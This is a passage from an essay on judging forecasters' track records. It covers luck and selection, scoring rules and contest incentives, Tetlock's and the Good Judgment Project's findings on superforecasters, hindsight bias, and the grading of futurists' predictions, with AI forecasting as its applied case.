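The remedy is to look back at forecasters' records in calm periods. Suppose ten calm periods came before the first crisis, and skilled people raise a false alarm in only 1% of calm periods. A skilled person then has a 90% chance of staying silent through all ten. If listeners count only people who stayed silent through all ten and then predicted the crisis, they exclude all 100 alarmists and are left with about nine people, all skilled.

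On *Freakonomics*, the economist Steven Levitt said that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and had been right twice in the previous fifteen years. He had to remind her of the thirteen years when she was wrong. Judging someone who predicts every year that AI progress is about to stall also requires counting the misses.

Counting only forecasters who rarely predicted a crisis in calm periods excludes habitual alarmists, but not people who guess occasionally. Suppose the 880 who never predicted a crisis instead predict one at random in 1% of periods. Each does so as rarely as a skilled forecaster, but with 880 of them, several will by chance predict a crisis just before it happens.

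| What listeners require | Skilled | Habitual alarmists | Occasional guessers | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct call | 10 | 100 | 8.8 | 8% |
| Two correct calls | 5 | 100 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Ten silent periods, then one correct call | 9.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 53% |
| Ten silent periods, then two correct calls | 4.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 98% |

In this larger field, we still need to count each forecaster's false alarms to judge whether a hit is evidence of skill. Without that count, a second hit doesn't help. Once the alarmists have been excluded, a second hit distinguishes skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

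Forecasts stated as probabilities should be scored differently from predictions that an event will happen. Someone who gives a crisis a 10% chance in each of ten periods is perfectly calibrated if one crisis occurs, so the other nine forecasts were not false alarms. A scorer therefore has to establish whether a dissenter predicted a disaster or only said it was more likely than other people thought.

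### The forecaster who always says no

The 880 who never predict a crisis are right in all ten calm periods. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes several people like them. A security guard ignores every noise because he assumes it is the wind. A futurist replies to every claimed breakthrough that nothing will change, and gets the best Brier score of all. Alexander says a rock with their usual answer carved on it could replace either of them.

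The essay also describes how institutions come to select such people. In its example, an island's volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year, and the queen employs experts to warn of it. Some study the lava and occasionally raise the alarm. Others secretly belong to a cult that always predicts no eruption. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident cultists, and after 500 years only cultists are left to advise her successor when the ground starts to shake. The chance of 500 years without an eruption is 61%.

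Keeping Brier scores, where lower is better, would give the island's honest experts only limited help. Someone who says 0% every year can expect a score of 0.001, and someone who correctly says 0.1% can expect 0.000999. A single warning of 10% in a year without an eruption worsens a score by as much as the correct forecaster can expect to gain over 10,000 years. Well-founded warnings do improve an expert's score eventually. If an expert gives ten warnings of 10% and one eruption follows, the nine warnings without an eruption add 0.09 to the expert's total, but the tenth gains 0.19 over someone who said 0% each time. Until the eruption comes, however, the expert who warned has the worse score.

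Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that the futurist would not win if people kept score, because sooner or later one of the supposedly impossible things happens. This is right under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 0% happens. The Brier score penalizes such misses less than Mowshowitz suggests. If 5% of the questions in a set resolve as yes, always forecasting 0% scores 0.05, slightly worse than the 0.0475 from always forecasting the 5% base rate. The always-no forecaster would still beat many people who tried to work out which unlikely events would happen.

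Mowshowitz also points out that it is often unclear what "nothing ever changes" implies for a particular question. For example, countries do fall into dictatorship, so over ten years and many countries the safe answer is that at least one will. Such questions are harder for a lazy sceptic. A more general check is discrimination. A skilled sceptic will have given higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't, even if all the probabilities were low.

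One heuristic on Alexander's list is that "this potential threat won't destroy the world". Alexander accepts that such statements are almost always true. But if ten experts dismiss AI catastrophe only because predicted catastrophes rarely arrive, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one expert's opinion. The danger is that people will count each expert as additional evidence and move from 99.9% confidence to 99.999% when they should have stayed at 99.9%.

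### Why prizes and fame reward exaggeration

Forecasters who understand all this may still exaggerate, because prizes for the top few reward risk-taking even under a proper scoring rule. MacKay saw this in the football tournaments at York. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes how one competitor combined several models and then searched for the entry most likely to win a top-five prize.

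*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* uses simulations to measure how much extreme forecasts improve a player's chance of ranking near the top. One simulated contest had ten yes-or-no questions and four groups of players. Three groups were equally skilled. The first reported its honest estimates, the second made every forecast a little more extreme, and the third took the forecast closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0% or 100%. The fourth group was unskilled, with errors up to four times as large. Over 10,000 runs, the players who gambled on a single question reached the top five most often, followed by the unskilled players, then those who exaggerated every forecast, and finally the honest skilled forecasters.

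If a player moves one forecast from 50% to 0% or 100%, their average Brier score over ten questions improves by 0.025 when the guess is right and worsens by 0.075 when it is wrong. This gamble makes the expected score worse, but half the time it lifts the player past everyone who stayed at 50%. A player who would not have won a prize anyway loses nothing by finishing lower.

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can improve their chance of placing near the top of a contest by misreporting them. In a simulated contest with five questions about quantities and 30 other players, a perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when misreporting two of the five forecasts. The incentive to misreport weakens as questions are added, and misreporting just one forecast helped much less once there were about ten questions.

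Some platforms have also encouraged exaggeration by accident. In 2021 the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave too much weight to early forecasts on questions that closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, the question stays open for a year and resolves as no. A forecaster who knew this would have maximized their expected score by stating 74% for those two weeks. A record of bold early forecasts on such a site may therefore partly reflect its scoring rule.

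Organisers can reduce the incentive by replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. This doesn't help much when forecasters mainly want reputation, because they can enter many contests and advertise only the ones that went well. The same paper suggests keeping winners anonymous, but this isn't possible for public commentators. Levitt observes that people who made a wild prediction that came true have a strong incentive to keep mentioning it, while nobody gains much from publishing a list of their failed predictions.

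Rewards can also push people towards the consensus. Levitt gives the example of pension fund managers, who are hard to blame for a mistake that everyone else made too. So an institution that publishes a cautious forecast may privately disagree with the consensus, and a commentator who makes an extreme forecast may privately hold a moderate view.

These incentives complicate Denrell and Fang's results. Denrell says they chose the *Wall Street Journal* survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But the newspaper named its most accurate economist, and Sohn's university calls the title one of the most prestigious honours in the profession. Some of the economists with many hits and large errors may have been gambling for the title instead of overreacting to news. Their extreme forecasts need discounting either way, but the gamblers may privately have better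 judgment than their published forecasts would indicate.

### When rare hits make up for a poor average

A dissenter's defenders can reply that averages are the wrong measure. *Freakonomics* compares bold forecasters with baseball's home-run hitters, who strike out often but win games. Denrell's interviewer similarly noted that one correct prediction can bring huge gains in the stock market. Denrell agreed but said that people who rely heavily on someone after such a success will probably not gain overall.

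Bold forecasters' predictions may still be useful, although that answer is right about taking them at their word. In the invented example above, the overreactor's average error was no better than that of someone who ignored all the evidence. Yet when the overreactor predicts an extreme outcome, the chance of that outcome rises from 2.3% to 18%. A listener who knew the overreactor's habits could halve every forecast and get exactly the careful forecaster's numbers. To do that, the listener needs the full list of the overreactor's forecasts, including the ones that failed.

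Whether it pays to act on a dissenter's warnings depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance of a crisis in a given period, h the share of crises that the dissenter warns of, and f the share of calm periods in which the dissenter gives a false alarm. Let B be the net benefit of having prepared when a crisis comes, and C the cost of preparing for nothing. Acting on every warning is better than never preparing if

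p × h × B > (1 − p) × f × C

If a crisis comes in one period out of twenty, the skilled commentators above, with h at 50% and f at 1%, are worth following even when B is only 0.4 times C. The habitual alarmists are worth following only when B is more than 19 times C. But preparing in every period is then worthwhile anyway, so their warnings don't help anyone decide when to prepare. Someone's warnings carry information only if h is greater than f, however much is at stake.

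Defenders of a dissenter with a poor average therefore have to show how many crises the dissenter warned of, how many came without a warning, and how many warnings were not followed by a crisis. The size of the possible disaster affects only B, which is the same whoever gives the warning. For human extinction, h cannot be measured, so any evidence about h has to come from smaller events that a dissenter's view of AI also predicts.

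## What geopolitical tournaments show about lasting skill

Telling skilled dissenters from lucky ones takes a complete record of many people's forecasts, including the failures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such records in the 1980s after noticing, as Harford tells it, that respected analysts disagreed deeply about the Cold War. His resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), reported that experts generally forecast poorly, and that those who reasoned from one theory did worse. Tetlock's next project, funded by US intelligence agencies, found people who forecast world politics better than others did year after year.

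### Experts with one big idea

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. They made more than 82,000 predictions, inside and outside their own fields, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, or about 28,000 according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The larger figure probably counts the probability of each possible answer separately, since a question could have several. The questions covered events up to five years ahead. Those asked in 1988 included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

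On average, the experts did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Sophisticated statistical models beat them easily, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Knowing a subject well raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. The investment research site CXO Advisory reports that hedgehogs did worse because they predicted too much change, and that their long-term forecasts were especially weak. Even the most foxlike experts did much worse than the statistical models.

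Hedgehogs also learned less from surprises than foxes did. When experts estimate how likely an event is if their theory is right and how likely it is if the theory is wrong, those estimates imply how much their confidence in the theory should change once the outcome is known. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that surprised foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the required amount, and surprised hedgehogs by 19%. If an expert's own odds implied a fall in confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs changed their confidence in the wrong direction.

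Some dissenters on AI also reason from a single theory, for example that any highly capable system will seek power, or that language models can never really reason. Tetlock's results are a reason to trust them less than someone who weighs several theories, at least until there is a track record to judge by. The hedgehogs' habit of predicting too much change might hurt their accuracy less in a field that changes as fast as AI does, but their failure to adjust after a surprise would hurt it in any field.

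*Expert Political Judgment* also recorded how forecasters excuse a miss. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), they say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Someone who expected an AI disaster by a certain year can use either excuse, and so can someone who expected progress to stall. The excuse may be true, but a theory that no miss can count against shouldn't get much credit for its hits.

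### How far accuracy lasted

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament. Five university groups competed at first, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, who had to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of tests. They forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their answers until a question closed.

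At the end of each year, the project gave the most accurate 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster". After the first year, the researchers chose 60 people, five from each of twelve experimental groups, and put them into five elite teams of twelve for the second year.

People picked for an outstanding result usually do less well the next time, because part of the result was luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues (2014) saw no sign of it in the superforecasters' second year, when they beat every other group by a wide margin. This partly answers Aldous's doubt about picking winners, since the second year was a fresh test. Individual results were less consistent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports that accuracy had a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters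 kept their status. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* accordingly describes some regression to the mean.

A correlation of 0.65 is high, but it still allows a lot of regression to the mean. If it applies to the whole field and accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% would average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean in the first year and about 1.6 in the second, and only about 27% of them would make the top 2% again. Far more did, and the group didn't regress, so something besides lasting individual skill probably helped them in the second year, and the elite teams are the obvious candidate.

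*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner test because it studied forecasters who worked alone. It covered 515 of them over all four years, leaving out what superforecasters did after their promotion. Accuracy on a random half of each person's questions had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on the other half. The average person had answered 113 questions, or about 56 in each half. The formula that test designers use to predict the effect of shortening a test gives a correlation of only about 0.35 for two sets of ten questions.

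So forecasting skill exists, and a record of about fifty varied questions can reveal it. But the correlation of 0.75 may overstate how well the skill lasts, because both halves of the data came from the same years. A habit that happened to suit those years, such as expecting little to change, would have improved a person's score on both halves.

### Selection, training and teamwork

The project randomly assigned people to training and to teams so it could measure the effect of each. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

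The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project's scores ran from 0 to 2, and halving them puts them on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
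| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people working alone scored 8% better than untrained ones, and trained people in teams scored another 22% better. The comparison probably understates the effect of training, because some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before.

Superforecasters scored 32% better than trained teams over the same two weeks, but nobody knows how much of that gap existed before the researchers grouped them together. The superforecasters were more talented to begin with, had better teammates, and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 on ordinary teams. The project would have had to leave a random half of its best forecasters on ordinary teams to separate talent from the effect of elite teammates. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) concluded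 in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created. A dissenter who works alone and scores worse than a superforecaster may therefore be no less talented.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examined which traits and habits were associated with accuracy among 743 participants. The best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning and spotting patterns, were more open-minded, and knew more about politics. They deliberated longer, revised more often and treated forecasting as a skill to practise. These qualities overlap considerably. When Atanasov and colleagues controlled for how people revised their forecasts, scores on reasoning tests still predicted accuracy, but political knowledge and open-mindedness no longer did.

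Someone who seems open-minded and clever is more likely to forecast well than someone who doesn't, but a scored record is better evidence of skill. In the same study, training and habits of revision explained 28% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. The figure was 38% with psychological tests added, though for a smaller group of people, and 57% with past accuracy added instead.

### Bias, information and noise

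In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked what superforecasters did better. They illustrate the three parts of their model with someone who has to estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%.

A forecaster estimating the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice in a row sees the first toss and says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. This variation is information because it tracks the outcome. Another forecaster looks at an unrelated toss by mistake and also says 50% or 0%. That variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome. A third forecaster sees no tosses, wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and says 36%. This is bias because the forecasts are too high on average.

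To measure these in real forecasts, the model gives each event a hidden quantity Z\*, with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of it, Z. Then

bias = mean(Z) − mean(Z\*)

information = cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, Z\*)

where var is the variance and cov the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Someone with perfect information and no bias or noise would have Z equal to Z\* every time. The researchers estimated the three quantities for whole groups, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They scored every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so a positive bias means expecting too much change.

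| | Trained ordinary teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.28 |

How much lower noise improves the score depends on bias and information, so the researchers changed the three one at a time in all six possible orders and averaged the results. About half of the superforecasters' advantage over trained teams came from lower noise, 30% from lower bias and 19% from more information. The split is almost the same when superforecasters are compared with untrained people working alone. Under the model, superforecasters almost certainly had less noise and more information than trained teams, but the probability that they were less biased is only 73%.

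Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' accuracy came more from discipline in reducing noise than from unusually sharp readings of the news. This gives little support to the popular idea of a gifted dissenter who notices what everyone else has missed. But they define noise broadly, to include overconfidence and any disagreement within a group that is unrelated to the outcomes. Members of an elite team could see each other's forecasts, and would have become less noisy simply by moving closer together. The researchers also warn that reducing noise could make forecasters too uniform.

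The finding is also about individuals, whereas a dissenter competes with a consensus. Averaging cancels much of the noise in a group's forecasts if its members err independently, but it can't add information that none of them has. A noisy dissenter who knows something new may therefore add more to a consensus than a careful forecaster who agrees with it. The model could in principle test this for a named person, but so far it can estimate the three quantities only for groups.

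### Small and frequent changes of mind

How people revise their forecasts can also reveal skill, and listeners can observe this before any question resolves. In a study by Atanasov and colleagues, the typical forecaster working alone made about two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when revising. Superforecasters, who worked in elite teams, made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points.

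The researchers measured people's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. Among those who worked alone, people who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.146 (on the 0-to-1 scale), compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. The first group had better calibration and discrimination. People who often revisited a question and re-entered the same number did slightly worse than others.

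Making small revisions and revising frequently were both good habits, but they worked differently. People who made small revisions had better forecasts from the start and had less to correct. Those who revised frequently started out no better than others but improved as news came in.

But forecasters wouldn't become more accurate by forcing themselves to make smaller revisions. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller revisions, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved it very slightly. Small revisions are a sign of a good first estimate, and shrinking them doesn't make up for a bad one. The sign would also become less useful if listeners began to reward it, since anyone can move a forecast up and down by a point.

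The evidence that small revisions predict accuracy has a weakness. Where a question had a clear status quo, the status quo held 77% of the time. When nothing has happened and the deadline is approaching, a forecaster should lower the probability a little at a time, so such questions favour people who revise gradually. The researchers separately analysed the questions that ended in change, had no status quo or did not depend on timing. On these, frequent revision still predicted accuracy but small revisions no longer clearly did, possibly because only 165 people had answered enough of them. The researchers also accept that their findings may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where news arrives in a few big steps and large shifts are common. AI has had several such steps in 2026, so someone who made a large revision after October's mathematical results was not necessarily a poor forecaster.

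### Correct dissent or closeness to base rates

A superforecaster could have earned a good score by disagreeing with other people and being right, or by staying close to the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. The main studies of the tournament didn't score people separately on the questions where they differed most from the crowd, so they didn't test these explanations directly, but the published figures allow a rough check on the base-rate explanation.

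Satopää and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the 140 questions on which they compared superforecasters with other groups ended in a change from the status quo. Someone who gave every question a 20% chance of change would have had a Brier score of 0.16.

| Forecaster | Brier score 30 days before resolution |
|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.19 |
| Always 20% | 0.16 |
| Trained teams | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | 0.08 |

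Nobody knew the 20% base rate in advance, but even a rough guess at it, such as a constant forecast of 30%, would have scored 0.17 and beaten the untrained individuals. The superforecasters' score was half that of the constant forecast, so they must have been able to tell which changes were coming. Mellers and colleagues (2014) likewise found that much of the superforecasters' advantage came from this ability, known as discrimination.

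Good discrimination doesn't show that a superforecaster dissented successfully, because they could have leaned the same way as the crowd on nearly every question, only further. When superforecasters did disagree with the crowd, predicting less change usually improved their scores, with or without any insight, because most of the ordinary groups expected too much change. A tournament like this makes habitual sceptics look more skilled than they are, and habitual alarmists less. Its results can't be used to prefer dissenters who are less worried about AI unless AI is as uneventful as the events in the tournament's questions were.

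One question in the first year asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian between September and the end of December 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. An alarmist who had said 80% would have looked prescient. But events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the killing took everyone by surprise, so it doesn't show that the 20% was wrong.

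Superforecasters also sometimes relied too heavily on the status quo. About ten days before questions closed, they began to underestimate how often change would occur, and for a while they were more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were lowering their probabilities towards zero to try to win.

Tetlock's earlier study has the closest thing to evidence on bold thinkers. According to CXO Advisory, extremism slightly helped foxes, who draw on many ideas, and considerably hurt hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. The benefit to foxes was small, and an extreme view is not exactly the same as a forecast far from the consensus. Still, the result suggests that listeners should care less about how unusual a dissenter's conclusion is than about whether it rests on one argument or several.

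### From months to decades

The tournament's conditions favoured learning. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes forecast horizons of a few weeks to several months, so people found out quickly when they were wrong, and the project showed them their Brier scores. The topics ranged from bond yields to Ebola and Arctic sea ice. A good score across such a range is strong evidence of general skill, because no single belief could have produced it. A dissenter on AI usually forecasts on one subject, gets feedback slowly, and makes forecasts that are likely to be right or wrong together.

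The questions mostly rewarded people for expecting the next few months to resemble the last few, although Atanasov and colleagues point out that those years included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. That habit may not suit longer horizons. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, compares this problem to the saying that people overestimate what they can do in a week and underestimate what they can do in ten years. A forecaster who learned this habit from experience may not know where it came from or when to drop it. Superforecasters' doubts about AI catastrophe could rest partly on such a habit, though good short-term forecasters don't all agree about AI.

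Tetlock was pessimistic about long-range forecasting. *Superforecasting*, which Sempere quotes, says there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In the *Expert Political Judgment* data, accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

A 2023 follow-up by Tetlock and co-authors looks more encouraging. It scored experts' forecasts of up to 25 years on "slow-motion variables" in world politics, and Sempere reports a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years. The superforecasters scored slightly higher, 0.08, at one month, but on very different questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who knows only the base rate will also score 0.07 if about 8% of the events happen. A low score on slow-moving subjects may therefore mainly reflect how rarely things changed, and the experts' skill is how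 much they improved on that baseline. Long-range forecasters of AI can't rely on change being rare, because AI changes too fast.

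## How prophets are chosen in hindsight and how to grade old predictions

Tournament organisers record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Nobody does this for most public commentators, so their reputations depend on which predictions people recall and how they interpret the wording afterwards.

### How a reputation for prophecy forms

When many people make predictions, some come true by luck. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, describes how a forecaster can exploit this. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has an accuracy of 4%, but can present the 20 as the record of a great forecaster because almost nobody will check the other 480.

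After a surprising event, people look for predictions that match it, and vague ones match easily. In an interview, the inventor Buckminster Fuller predicted a "realistic accounting system" for wealth, based on energy. Some admirers now say Fuller predicted Bitcoin, because producing bitcoins uses electricity. Luu listened to the whole interview and found that Fuller was describing a different system, in which wealth could only increase because energy can't be destroyed.

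People also forget how common a prediction was. In 1964 Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would see as well as hear the person they telephoned. Gizmodo points out that futurists had predicted videophones dozens of times in the 1950s and 60s, and that Bell Labs was already working on the technology. A sceptical reader could conclude that Asimov was repeating a cliché.

Forecasters can also revise the record themselves. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Luu reports that when this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and that he much later denied having made any predictions. Someone who becomes famous by being chosen in hindsight may even forecast worse than most people, as Denrell and Fang found among economists.

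### What people remember having expected

Honest people misremember too. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once it is known. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) describes one of the first experiments on it. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

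For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. If their errors had been random, about half would have done so. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

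The researchers fitted a line to the typical answers. On that line, a student who had originally put an event at 30% remembered putting it at about 65% if they thought it had happened, and at about 26% if not. As a result, the students thought they had been surprised less often than they had. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered putting below 30% had.

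The sample was a small group of students, and only about half of those who made forecasts were in class for the second part (some of the others answered by post). The design also can't separate faulty memory from faulty reconstruction. This distinction matters little for judging prophets, because a commentator who honestly reports having "more or less expected" a crash could be making either mistake.

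Hindsight bias can hurt a skilled dissenter as well as help a lucky one. Commentators who gave an event a 30% chance may later sincerely claim to have expected it. If listeners also come to feel that they saw it coming, they will give too little credit to the few who actually predicted it. A dated record of the dissenter's forecast and the consensus corrects both errors.

### A fair way to grade old predictions

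A fair grader starts by choosing a body of work, such as everything a person published in one decade, and collecting every dated prediction in it. Choosing the texts in advance stops the grader from picking out famous hits. Next, someone who sees only the original words writes down what would count as right or wrong. Graders who don't know the author then look up what happened and sort the predictions into right, wrong and undecidable. Finally, the grader finds out what informed people expected when each prediction was made.

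Nobody can do all of this perfectly years later, because the person writing the criteria knows how history turned out and graders will recognise a famous prediction even without a name on it. Mixing in predictions that other people made in the same years makes the author harder to identify and gives the grader something to compare the results with.

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study that followed some of these steps. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb took predictions only from their non-fiction, which wasn't what they were famous for. It searched 475 files, covering about a third of that non-fiction, and offered readers $5 for each entry they could show to be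 wrong. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the author's average time span.

The table covers predictions about 30 or more years ahead. The last three columns show how the hit rate changes depending on how you count ambiguous predictions and near misses, which Arb put in a single category.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving these out | Counting them as wrong | Counting them as right |
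|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

The treatment of ambiguous predictions and near misses matters more in small subsets. Karnofsky's strictest category contains only difficult predictions about technology that came with a date. In that category, leaving out the ambiguous predictions and near misses gives Asimov a hit rate of 83%, while counting them as wrong gives him 50%.

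Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). This separates the writers better than the overall hit rate does. On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large if the predictions were independent, but many of Heinlein's were about space travel and so probably failed together. The raters also had to guess what people once thought, when they already knew what had happened. A scorer lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions, about communications satellites, to 3, so Karnofsky no longer listed it as a strict-category hit, though he disagreed with the change.

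### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "fine" and that people should therefore take long-range AI forecasts seriously. His reason was that the people making the AI forecasts put in far more work than the three writers did. He conceded that there is no clear standard for a good hit rate.

Luu thinks the grading was too lenient, because near misses should count as misses and some of the "unambiguously right" predictions did not predict anything. One said that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, so it would not have been wrong if society hadn't done so. Another was a string of questions about computers in professional sport. But Luu accepts that even under stricter rules, the three writers would do much better than the professional futurists in Luu's own study.

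Luu took those futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing them by reputation, and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon scored only 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions too vague to grade.

Graders have scored Kurzweil's predictions very differently. Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, wrote that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found 4 correct out of 59. Counting the borderline cases as correct would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

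Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about how to interpret volunteers' grades of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Karnofsky reported that 52% were plainly false, and that false and weakly false verdicts outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. The volunteers chose "true" 12% of the time, but Luu objects that this is a share of votes, not of predictions. When Luu averages the votes on each prediction, only 3 of the 105 come out as true. This objection is right, but averaging also pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so fewer come out as either true or plainly false. By the same method, 32 of the 105 (30%) come out as false, well below the 52% that Karnofsky reported.

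Hit rates also depend on how bold the predictions were. Luu says the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be dull, such as the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 public bets, but mostly by taking the safe side against people making extreme claims, in one case at odds of 1 to 100. His record shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but not whether he could identify a coming upheaval before others did.

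The two gradings agree on more than the argument suggests. Both find that bold technological predictions made decades ahead often fail, and that some people predict much better than others. Neither shows that any of these people beat the informed opinion of their time, because neither scored a consensus view on the same predictions. Arb's difficulty ratings are the closest either grading comes to that comparison.

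### Can listeners recognise a Cassandra?

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, studied disasters in which officials had ignored an expert's warning, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They call such experts Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies of disaster nobody believed. From these cases they drew up a checklist covering the warning, the person giving it, the people who must act on it, and the critics. Their typical Cassandra is a proven expert who reasons from data, questions accepted views, feels personally responsible for raising the alarm, and often does so in a way that puts people off. The warning tends to sound outlandish or describe something that has never happened before.

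Clarke and Eddy derived the checklist from people who turned out to be right, and did not test it on a matching group who had warned of disasters that never came. Without that group, nobody can tell which traits mark a correct warning and which are common to everyone who warns of disaster. Ehrlich would have done well on much of the checklist, because he was a professional biologist who cited population figures, rejected the accepted view and felt a duty to warn the public.

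In an invented example, 100 people warn of disasters and 10 of them are right. Eight of those 10 fit the Cassandra profile, but so do 54 of the 90 who are wrong. A warner who fits the profile therefore has a 13% chance of being right, compared with 10% for all warners. If only 9 of the 90 had fitted it, that chance would have been 47%. The checklist's value depends almost entirely on how many mistaken warners fit the profile, and the book's past cases include no mistaken warners.

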